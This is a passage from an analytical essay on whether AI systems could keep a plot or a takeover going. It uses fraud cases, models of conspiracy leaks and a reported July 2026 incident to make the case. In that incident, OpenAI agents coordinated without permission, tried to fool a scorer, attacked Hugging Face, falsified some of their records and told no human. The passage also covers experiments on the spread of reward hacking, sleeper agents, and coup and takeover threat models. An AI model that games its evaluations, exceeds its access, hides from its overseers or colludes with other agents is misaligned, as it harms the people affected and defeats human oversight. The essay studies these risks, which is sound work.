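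A delay helps only if the gap between the account and the facts is shrinking. In a Ponzi scheme the gap grows, because every false profit is another sum a client may ask for. More skill would have let Madoff's fraud grow larger, but it would not have produced $7 billion in December 2008. At Wirecard, too, each year's invented revenue added to the profits the company had to account for, so the answer to the test is no in both cases.

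Theranos could in principle have made its claims true by building the device Holmes promised, and she may well have hoped for this. But by the time Carreyrou's article appeared, the company had worked on the problem for 12 years, had hundreds of millions of dollars, and still lacked the scientific result it needed. A more convincing account of the business could not have produced that result. It is less clear whether a better planner could have produced it by directing the research, though nobody has shown that the promised range of tests was possible with so little blood.

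FTX is the most doubtful case. RTTNews' *Appeals Court Upholds Sam Bankman-Fried Fraud Conviction, Dashing Bid For New Trial* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued FTX's investments might eventually have repaid the customers, and that the appeals court did not accept this as grounds for a new trial. The bankruptcy administrators have repaid most customers more than their holdings were worth in dollars in November 2022, partly because cryptocurrency prices recovered. So if someone had prevented the run, the gap might have closed. But the customers wanted their money that week, and lasting until the gap closed would have required luck with prices as well as skill.

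The main bottleneck at Madoff's firm and at FTX was therefore cash, and at Theranos it was a working product, both of which are logistical. Wirecard also lacked the money, but it collapsed because banks refused to confirm its claims, which is a social bottleneck. For years, the need for outside confirmation did not stop Wirecard or Madoff, because overseers accepted documents from the suspect or his associates. A convincing false account no longer helped once somebody asked the right third party and acted on the answer.

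A more capable AI planner would be better at keeping a long false account consistent, and it could write the documents without Madoff's back-office staff. It still could not pay out money it did not have. Independent confirmation is a weaker obstacle, because bank records are data and many takeover threat models include an AI that can break into other organisations' computers. Such an AI might be able to falsify the records an auditor consults, so the check would be only as reliable as the security of the systems that hold them.

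### Whether the exposed frauds were the clumsy ones

These cases may mislead us because competent fraudsters never reach a courtroom. The best estimate is that only a third of frauds come to light. If clumsy fraudsters are more likely to be caught, the known cases make fraud look harder than it is and fraudsters look less able than they are.

But Madoff's record suggests that survival is a poor measure of skill. His fraud lasted at least twenty times as long as the typical case in the ACFE's figures, even though he contradicted himself to examiners, and outsiders used public information to work out that his results were impossible. He survived because the SEC did not make a few simple enquiries. Many undiscovered frauds may be just as clumsy and survive because overseers never looked. The extra frauds found among Arthur Andersen's former clients are consistent with this, but they do not rule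 out other frauds so skilful that even close scrutiny missed them.

Skilful fraudsters may also choose lies that are less likely to be tested. Madoff and Bankman-Fried had promised to return money on demand, so each withdrawal tested their claims. A company that slightly overstates the value of a building it never means to sell may face no such test. The known cases are good evidence that planning cannot replace missing cash when creditors demand it, but much weaker evidence about false claims that nobody ever has to back with money.

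An AI system's false account of its own goals would be closer to the second kind. No outside party can confirm what a system wants the way a bank can confirm a company's balance. Its developers can observe its behavior and examine its internal workings, but a system that behaves well while it waits gives them less to find than Madoff gave the SEC. Its claim to be harmless might not be decisively tested until it acted against them.

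## How secrecy depends on the number of participants

Even when no outsider can check a false account, an insider can expose it, as two laboratory employees did at Theranos. A *defection* is a participant's refusal, desertion or disclosure that harms the plot. Each additional participant might defect, so large plots should be harder to keep secret than small ones. How much harder depends on how likely each participant is to talk and whether participants decide separately.

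### Grimes's model

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes examines whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true without any insider having exposed them. His model assumes that each participant has the same small chance of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident. It also assumes that participants leak independently and that a single leak ends the conspiracy. The model ignores discovery by outsiders.

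Let p be each person's chance of leaking in a year and N the number of participants. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that somebody does is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Grimes treats φ as the rate at which leaks arrive. The probability L that the secret has come out after t years is then

L = 1 − exp(−φt),

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose p is 4 in a million and 1,000 people take part. Then φ is about 0.004, or one leak every 250 years on average. Over 25 years φt is about 0.1, and L is about 9.5%.

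Grimes estimated p from three programmes that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each one, Grimes assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the exposure happened, and solved the formula for p.

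| Programme | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to give the conspirators the best chance. At that rate, a group that wants to keep the risk of exposure below 5% can have about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, 1,257 if it must last ten and 125 if it must last a century.

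The estimated chance that a conspiracy of 1,000 people is exposed within 25 years depends almost entirely on which scandal is used to estimate the leak rate. It is 9.7% with the PRISM rate and 99.6% with the FBI rate. The paper's figures therefore don't settle whether conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", as it concludes.

### The published correction and a remaining oddity

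Grimes also modelled conspiracies that shrink as their members die or leave. The original paper applied the formula for a constant leak rate to a falling one, so the calculated probability that the secret had already come out rose and then fell. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. A reader, nmrqip (2016), compared the result to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

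Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing rate over time instead:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds).

In one of the paper's examples, 5,000 people share a secret, half of those remaining leave every ten years, and p is 5 in a million. The original curve peaked at 12% after 14 years, while the corrected curve keeps rising towards about 30%. The correction does not change the results for groups of constant size, including all the figures above.

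The corrected formula has another problem. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people take part. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measures time in weeks, which raises the limit to one leak a week. With about 2.1 million conspirators, exposure becomes more likely than not after 5 weeks in this version, but only after 36 weeks in the yearly one. Using pN as the leak rate avoids the problem, and the example with 1,000 people still comes to 9.5%, so the flaw matters only for very large groups.

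### What three exposed programmes can tell us

The leak rate is estimated from only three cases. As with frauds, conspiracies that nobody has exposed are missing from the sample, which makes the estimate too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection and adds that the three programmes had little in common. The Tuskegee doctors published their findings in medical journals, which most plotters would not do.

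Grimes's headcounts push the estimate the other way. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate per person a hundred times higher. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people would almost certainly leak within 25 years. Grimes chose large headcounts because they favour the conspirators. But he also counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as party to a faked moon landing, whereas Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough.

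Grimes replied in 2021 that dividing up the work can't protect a scientific conspiracy, because other scientists check published results. This is a reasonable answer for climate research or vaccines, but it wouldn't apply to a plot whose work outsiders never examine.

Hagen also objects to Grimes's figure of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when the doctors were withholding penicillin they knew would work, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using 40 years would lower the leak rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. Hagen concludes that, given this precedent, nobody can dismiss a theory about a similar number of people just because the secret would have had to last for decades. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the model, which gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years even at the PRISM rate.

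People may also disbelieve a leak. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the laboratory's methods before the scandal became public.

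Grimes dated each exposure from the disclosure that finally succeeded in exposing the programme, so his rates measure only leaks that people believed, which are rarer than leaks overall. None of the three men he credits with exposing the programmes had helped to run them. His estimates therefore reflect how often someone close to a plot finds proof and acts on it more than how often plotters betray each other.

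### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the public until August 1945, even though it had a hundred thousand workers. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, and managers divided the work so that few people knew its purpose.

Information still leaked constantly. The Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Spread over a hundred thousand workers and about two years, the 1,500 cases give a yearly disclosure rate per worker more than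 a thousand times Grimes's lowest rate. Most of these leaks revealed too little to expose the project.

The investigators missed the serious leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and several others were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Secrecy News' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) recounts that officials in 1944 believed they had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies. The Soviet government had no wish to tell the public, so the project stayed secret from most of the world even though the leak to the Soviets mattered greatly. For a plot, too, the danger of a leak depends on who hears it and whether they can and want to stop the plot.

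The official history attributes the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. FAS contrasts these motives with fear of punishment. If that is correct, the workers' choices to keep the secret were not fully independent, because the same loyalty kept many of them silent.

### A thousand people or a thousand copies

Copies of one AI model could be much more alike than wartime workers. Suppose each of 1,000 participants has a 1% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If they all make the same decision, it is 0.99. The average number of reports is ten in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the participants decide independently.

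Sharing a disposition helps plotters keep a secret, because a single defection can ruin it, but it can hurt them in other parts of a plot, such as checking the plan for mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails when either belief is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Secrecy resembles the first task, and checking a plan resembles the second, since only one checker needs to notice the flaw. A thousand identical copies might therefore all keep the secret and all overlook the same fatal flaw.

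### Why real copies fall in between

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers the model learns in training, but they may receive different instructions and read different documents. They also generate text partly at random. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that copies tend to hold similar beliefs, though their reasoning can lead them to different conclusions even from the same starting text.

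Copies of a model can behave very uniformly when given the same prompt. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. The models made each choice in a fresh conversation. When the payoffs gave it no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 reasoned about the game and then, in all 1,440 replies, picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Swapping the order therefore changed every copy's choice.

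Beaumaster and Schrater measured how often three copies of the same model all misjudged the same teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. All three copies would have been wrong together about 0.15% of the time if their errors were independent, and 11% of the time if their errors were identical. They were wrong together 9% of the time, which is close to the rate for identical errors. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. It was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. These are mistakes about teammates, and copies' decisions about whether to report a plot might vary more or less than these mistakes did.

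Small differences in instructions can also make copies of the same model act differently. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that could all write to the same storage but hadn't been told it was shared. One model's agents coordinated through it in all 50 trials. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents coordinated in only 1 of 50 trials.

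We can add this variation to the earlier calculation. Suppose the 1,000 copies are split among different sets of instructions, copies with the same set always act alike, and each set independently has a 1% chance of leading to a report. With 10 sets, the probability of silence is about 90%, and with 100 sets it is about 37%. The probability therefore depends on the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of copies.

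A very large plot would need extreme uniformity to stay secret. Suppose the copies of an AI are all disposed to stay silent, but each still has an independent one-in-a-million chance of reporting during the plot. A thousand copies would then all stay silent 99.9% of the time, but a million copies only about 37% of the time. In July 2026, over 90% of the 533 AI agents active on a message board during an attack on the company Hugging Face joined in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Even with participation that high, a few dozen dissenters could expose a plot if they told someone.

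### Copies as informants

If copies of an AI share a disposition to report misconduct, every copy is a potential informant. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated. Claude Opus agents mentioned the cheating in 90% of their final reports, and in 97% when they had been told to expect an auditor. Claude Sonnet agents mentioned it in 87% of reports whether or not they expected an auditor, and agents based on other models did so in at most 20%. Even at a 90% reporting rate, two copies acting independently would both stay silent only 1% of the time.

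But a plot starts only if some copy wants it to. If copies are nearly identical, the existence of a plot is evidence that the others will go along with it. Among copies of the same model, a shared disposition to report plots would therefore help mainly by preventing them rather than by exposing them. It could more readily expose a plot that also needed help from a different model, or from copies whose instructions gave them different aims.

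Developers could encourage reporting. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying an agent a bounty when an overseer verifies its report of collusion. *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that AI systems inside a company can already read files and messages that would contain evidence of misconduct. As with Klein and Drake, someone would still have to believe the report. The same report from a thousand copies may be little better evidence than a report from one, since they could all have made the same mistake.

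Training can also change the disposition of all later copies of a model at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model in simulated safety scenarios at successive stages of its training. At every stage, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. In another scenario, none of 2,400 agents took control from a human committee. But agents reported problems to humans less often as training went on, and reporting recovered only in the doctored-report scenario. If an agent refuses to help with a plot but doesn't report it, the plot loses a participant but isn't exposed.

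## What AI agents did when they coordinated without permission in July 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI worked together on projects that nobody had authorised, and investigators found no sign that any of them told a human. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, published their investigation in August.

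OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security problems that an agent must solve in one specified way. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the problems can't be solved that way. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

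Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any problem without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how each agent had reached its answer. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The attack forced an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

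### The investigation and its limits

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, answering seven questions they had agreed with the company. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July onwards. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or what happened after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

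They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that wrote them. An early version of this check showed that their first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied more. The final set covered a little over 90%.

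The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. They noticed no lies in its analysis but say they may have missed some. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records, mostly in small and obvious tests. The number of agents and messages is therefore more reliable than the counts of what agents wanted or considered, which depend on an AI model's interpretation of the agents' reasoning.

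### Who joined and who kept quiet

The need for others' cooperation, which stopped Yoon in Seoul, hardly slowed these agents. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon took part, some only briefly.

That figure is weak evidence of how a typical copy would behave. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them, and nobody knows what the rest would have done if they had found it.

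Some agents also risked their own results for the group. Several projects needed experiments that could end the run of the agent that tried them, so the lessons would mainly help others. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers and pressured reluctant ones. One volunteer's run ended right after its experiment, and the others warned against repeating it. Another asked for a two-hour delay, then apparently went ahead after a second agent told it to keep its promise. A third, which had most of its budget left, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

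Those words suggest that the sacrifice may have cost little. Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, because they had already seen the answer and thought the scorer would hold this against them. Let p be an agent's chance of passing if it declines the experiment, r the chance that the experiment ruins its run, and B the number of extra passes it expects the other agents to gain. If it values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should volunteer when

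wB > rp.

Suppose r is 0.5 and B is 1. An agent with an 80% chance of passing should volunteer only if w is above 0.4. If its chance is 2%, the threshold drops to 0.01, so an agent that expects to fail can volunteer even if it cares very little about the others.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents took risks when the benefit to the group looked large but often declined when it looked small. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

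The absence of free-riding is harder to explain by hopelessness. Any of the hundreds of agents could have worked only on its own problem and left the general research to the rest. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents doing this, although agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks. One possible cause is training, since an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues the company had taught its agents to collaborate in some settings. If so, agents trained differently might cooperate less.

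A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that there was no user to tell. But the agents had internet access by then, and Cotra remarks that they could have sent an email. Most of the agents were copies of one model with similar instructions, so their choices were probably correlated. The silence of 1,200 such agents is therefore weaker evidence that reports are rare than the silence of 1,200 independent agents would be.

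AI agents sometimes object when other agents break the rules. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% acted as whistleblowers, warning the others, boycotting the cheats or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because the researchers had given them no way to enforce the rules.

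At OpenAI, the agents' silence mattered because the company's own monitoring had failed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. The agents had made little effort to hide from people. As with Madoff, the secret lasted mainly because the overseers did not look in the right place. OpenAI had an earlier hint on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of a shared system brought the system down. The company investigated, fixed a security weakness and restarted its tests three days later.

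### A refusal and a veto

A few agents objected. One concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and decided not to take part. A second agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it had no right to.

A third agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It first asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Both agents were probably involved in hacking at the time, so their scruples restricted their methods without making them question the project.

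These objections did not slow the attack, because other agents could do the same work. In Seoul, the plotters could not quickly replace the soldiers who held back inside the National Assembly. A refusal harms a plot only if whoever refuses is hard to replace, and a copy of an AI model is easy to replace as long as most of the other copies are willing.

Most agents that noticed an ethical problem carried on. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

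### How cheating spreads between agents

We can't determine from the transcripts how much the example of peers mattered, because most of the agents that found the board were already cheating. An experiment can separate the effect of peers from prior cheating by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% of them used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

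Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only a cheat would pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

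Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy a cheat. A label marking the cheat as accepted may act as permission, and the cheat shows them a method that works. The evidence supports both. When the record marked a cheat as accepted but added that an audit had later reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

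Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neighbours may have had less influence than this gap suggests, because problems that tempt one agent to cheat may also tempt the agents around it. The experiments that changed only a label are better evidence of cause and effect.

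Dissent helped most when it came early. When the record showed one cheater and its work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and to two after a second warning. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. In a plot among AI agents, an objector might therefore do far more good by speaking up before the first success than by waiting.

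Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a peer's accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

The habit of cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. When that problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. The experiments also covered only one kind of misconduct, and in most of them the researchers planted the first cheat. Attacking a company is a much larger step than passing a faulty test, so the 94% does not estimate the chance that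 an agent would join such an attack.

### Why the agents' projects failed

By 13 July, the agents had cooperated widely but had found no general way to fool the scorer. They did achieve some partial results that an agent working alone probably could not have.

The agents' most important mistake was trying to get past a check that OpenAI was not using. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out in the first few hours. This was a cognitive failure, because the false belief that the check was in use kept them from submitting answers they already had. The belief was reasonable, since it came from the test's own paper and they had no easy way to see OpenAI's settings. But an agent with an impossible problem had little to lose by submitting its answer anyway, so better judgement could have changed the outcome without more people,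 time or equipment. Some agents may have passed this way, since the investigators did not closely study the final submissions.

The agents also made bad forecasts. Several projects depended on when the agents' machines would restart, and agents kept announcing patterns from very few cases. After two large waves of restarts, one agent predicted a third at a similar interval and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later. This overconfidence was a cognitive failure, but a perfect forecaster might not have done much better with so little data, and a correct forecast would not by itself have fooled the scorer.

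The agents mostly wanted the same thing, but some still broke the rules they had invented for sharing resources. Under these rules, an agent could own a piece of work, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. The rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of one shared resource stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over, and the owner thanked it on returning. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Others ignored requests to hold off, overwrote each other's work or posted under the wrong name. Better rules might have prevented some of this, but no agent could make hundreds of others follow them.

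The agents failed to find a general way past the scorer mainly because they lacked access and time. Later events support this. In the podcast, Cotra says OpenAI's own report indicates that agents running on a different model found the earlier messages and built on them. By 19 July they had completed one of the first group's unfinished projects. A human conspiracy usually loses much of its knowledge when its members disappear, but the first group had written down a great deal of what it knew.

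The agents lost their coordinators for a logistical reason too. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July many runs stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had gone. Nobody has explained why. The investigators think an outside process stopped them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. The agents could have prepared more deputies, but planning alone could not end their dependence on computers that other people controlled. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

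### A warning, or only a test score

Cotra says in the podcast that the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". Cotra has also written that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Platformer reports that new accounts of the attack, including Cotra's, revived discussion of whether lawmakers should hurry to find ways to pace AI development.

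The comparison rests on how these agents differed from earlier ones. Earlier cheating typically involved one agent looking for a shortcut over minutes or hours, whereas these agents worked together on projects for days. They also sought abilities that might be useful later, without a definite plan for using them. Cotra fears that more capable agents could secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, recruit later models and gradually gain control of the company's work.

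Cotra finds it most reassuring that the agents scarcely thought about humans. But this may be because the paper they had read described an automatic scorer, which they then tried to fool. Cotra thinks they might have worked just as hard to deceive people if the paper had described human reviewers. This is conjecture, but the same models know a good deal about people and talk to them as chatbots.

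On one reading, the agents were trying to get a high test score rather than gain power. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report treats the behaviour as an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a method its trainers did not intend. A passage quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten likewise calls the incident an example of an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways".

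The motives the investigators found mostly support this reply, but it is less comforting than it sounds. In the DeepMind researchers' threat model, a system seeks power because power helps with some other goal. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared computing resources or login details, and a test score was enough to motivate that interest.

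Still, the agents' interest was limited. One of the main coordinators sent agents into Hugging Face's systems to look for a connection to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when they found none. The claim of "more than halfway" is also hard to assess, because going the rest of the way would mean facing opponents who fight back, and nothing in July tested the agents against armed force or even a prolonged defence. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the agents still running assumed this was a temporary fault and decided to wait.

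## Whether AI labour could replace human accomplices

The strongest reply to the argument from failed plots is that an AI system may not need human accomplices. If machines can do the work of accomplices, a plotter doesn't have to win anyone over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, needed almost no help from people.

The reply does not assume that AI plans better than people, because it replaces the people whom the counterfactual test holds fixed. One can accept that no amount of cleverness would have saved Yoon and still think that a ruler with obedient machines would have succeeded, or that the machines could have taken power for themselves. Either outcome would require enough AI systems to do the work, and those systems would have to control the weapons, factories and offices that people control now.

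### Karnofsky's estimate of numbers

Holden Karnofsky's essay in Cold Takes is mostly about how many AI systems there could be. He imagines that around 2036 developers build a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it would already have enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

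The figures come from a framework by Ajeya Cotra. Training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and each copy then needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the two gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the system could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says "several hundred million", which is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find cheaper ways to run themselves.

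These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion can hold even if they are far off. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would still be about 3 million copies, more than the number of US troops. The assumption about cooperation matters more. Karnofsky stipulates that the AIs work together to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could win. The July agents did cooperate on a large scale, but they were mostly trying to get a high test score. Their behaviour is some evidence that copies can work together, but very little evidence that they would all try to overthrow anyone.

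Large numbers also don't give the AIs control of anything physical. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about such people, and therefore about AIs without bodies. But those people would need somebody or something on Earth to act for them. So would the AIs, and humans could also switch off the AIs' servers.

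Karnofsky expects the AIs to overcome both problems. Businesses and armies may put them in charge of robots and weapons for ordinary reasons, such as profit. The AIs might also find human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or promising them a good place in the new order, but these allies could defect like any other accomplices. Only the first route avoids the social bottleneck, and it depends on where people choose to use AI.

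### From loyal machines to machines acting for themselves

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone seeking power could exploit those choices. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the report in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The report concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and breaking into computers. It identifies three risk factors.

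One risk Davidson and colleagues describe is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Like Amodei, they think such a leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers. They worry most about the armed forces, but add that strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Another possibility is secret loyalty. A company's chief executive, for example, could have a system trained to serve him while it appeared to serve the public. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, perhaps eventually to systems that an army used. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models trained to hide an aim until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations.

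The last factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves, leaving everyone else with worse advice and cyber defences.

Davidson and colleagues say that their threat models largely carry over to AI systems that seize power for themselves. The claim is most convincing for secret loyalty, since a system with a planted loyalty and one with an unintended goal both look obedient but aren't. A person has to plant a loyalty deliberately and may leave evidence, whereas an unintended goal can arise in training without anyone knowing.

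The point about a loyal workforce applies less well to an AI system than to a president. A president can order the army to buy obedient machines, but an AI system has no authority to install itself, so it must wait for people to do so or influence them to. This difference matters less once the system is in place, because the soldiers it replaced can no longer refuse orders, whether from a president or an AI.

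Exclusive access is a mixed case. An AI system can always use its own abilities, but its developers can use other copies of it, or other models, to defend themselves. How much this helps depends on whether those copies side with the developers.

Forecasts about human power grabs suggest how much existing authority helps. The post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys the people controlling it. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The estimate for routes that involve only the leader of an AI company is lower, at about 8% in total, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates, and because they assume obedient AI, they are not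 estimates of AI takeover. But an AI acting for itself would also have to get past governments, and it would lack even a company's legal standing.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter may not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. But such a plot still depends on people, because the officers of those other units must decide to stay out. In Singh's theory, they decide by guessing who will win. We can't tell from past coups whether officers would expect a partly automated force to win and stand aside, or would be more willing to fight machines than their own colleagues.

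### Cotra's argument from dependence

If the AIs' control of physical things depends on people's choices, we need a reason to expect people to choose badly. Cotra offers one in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, arguing that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix weaknesses as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may need it to detect frauds too subtle and numerous for people to follow, and police may need it to deal with intelligent drones. Eventually, Cotra argues, every country's military would depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

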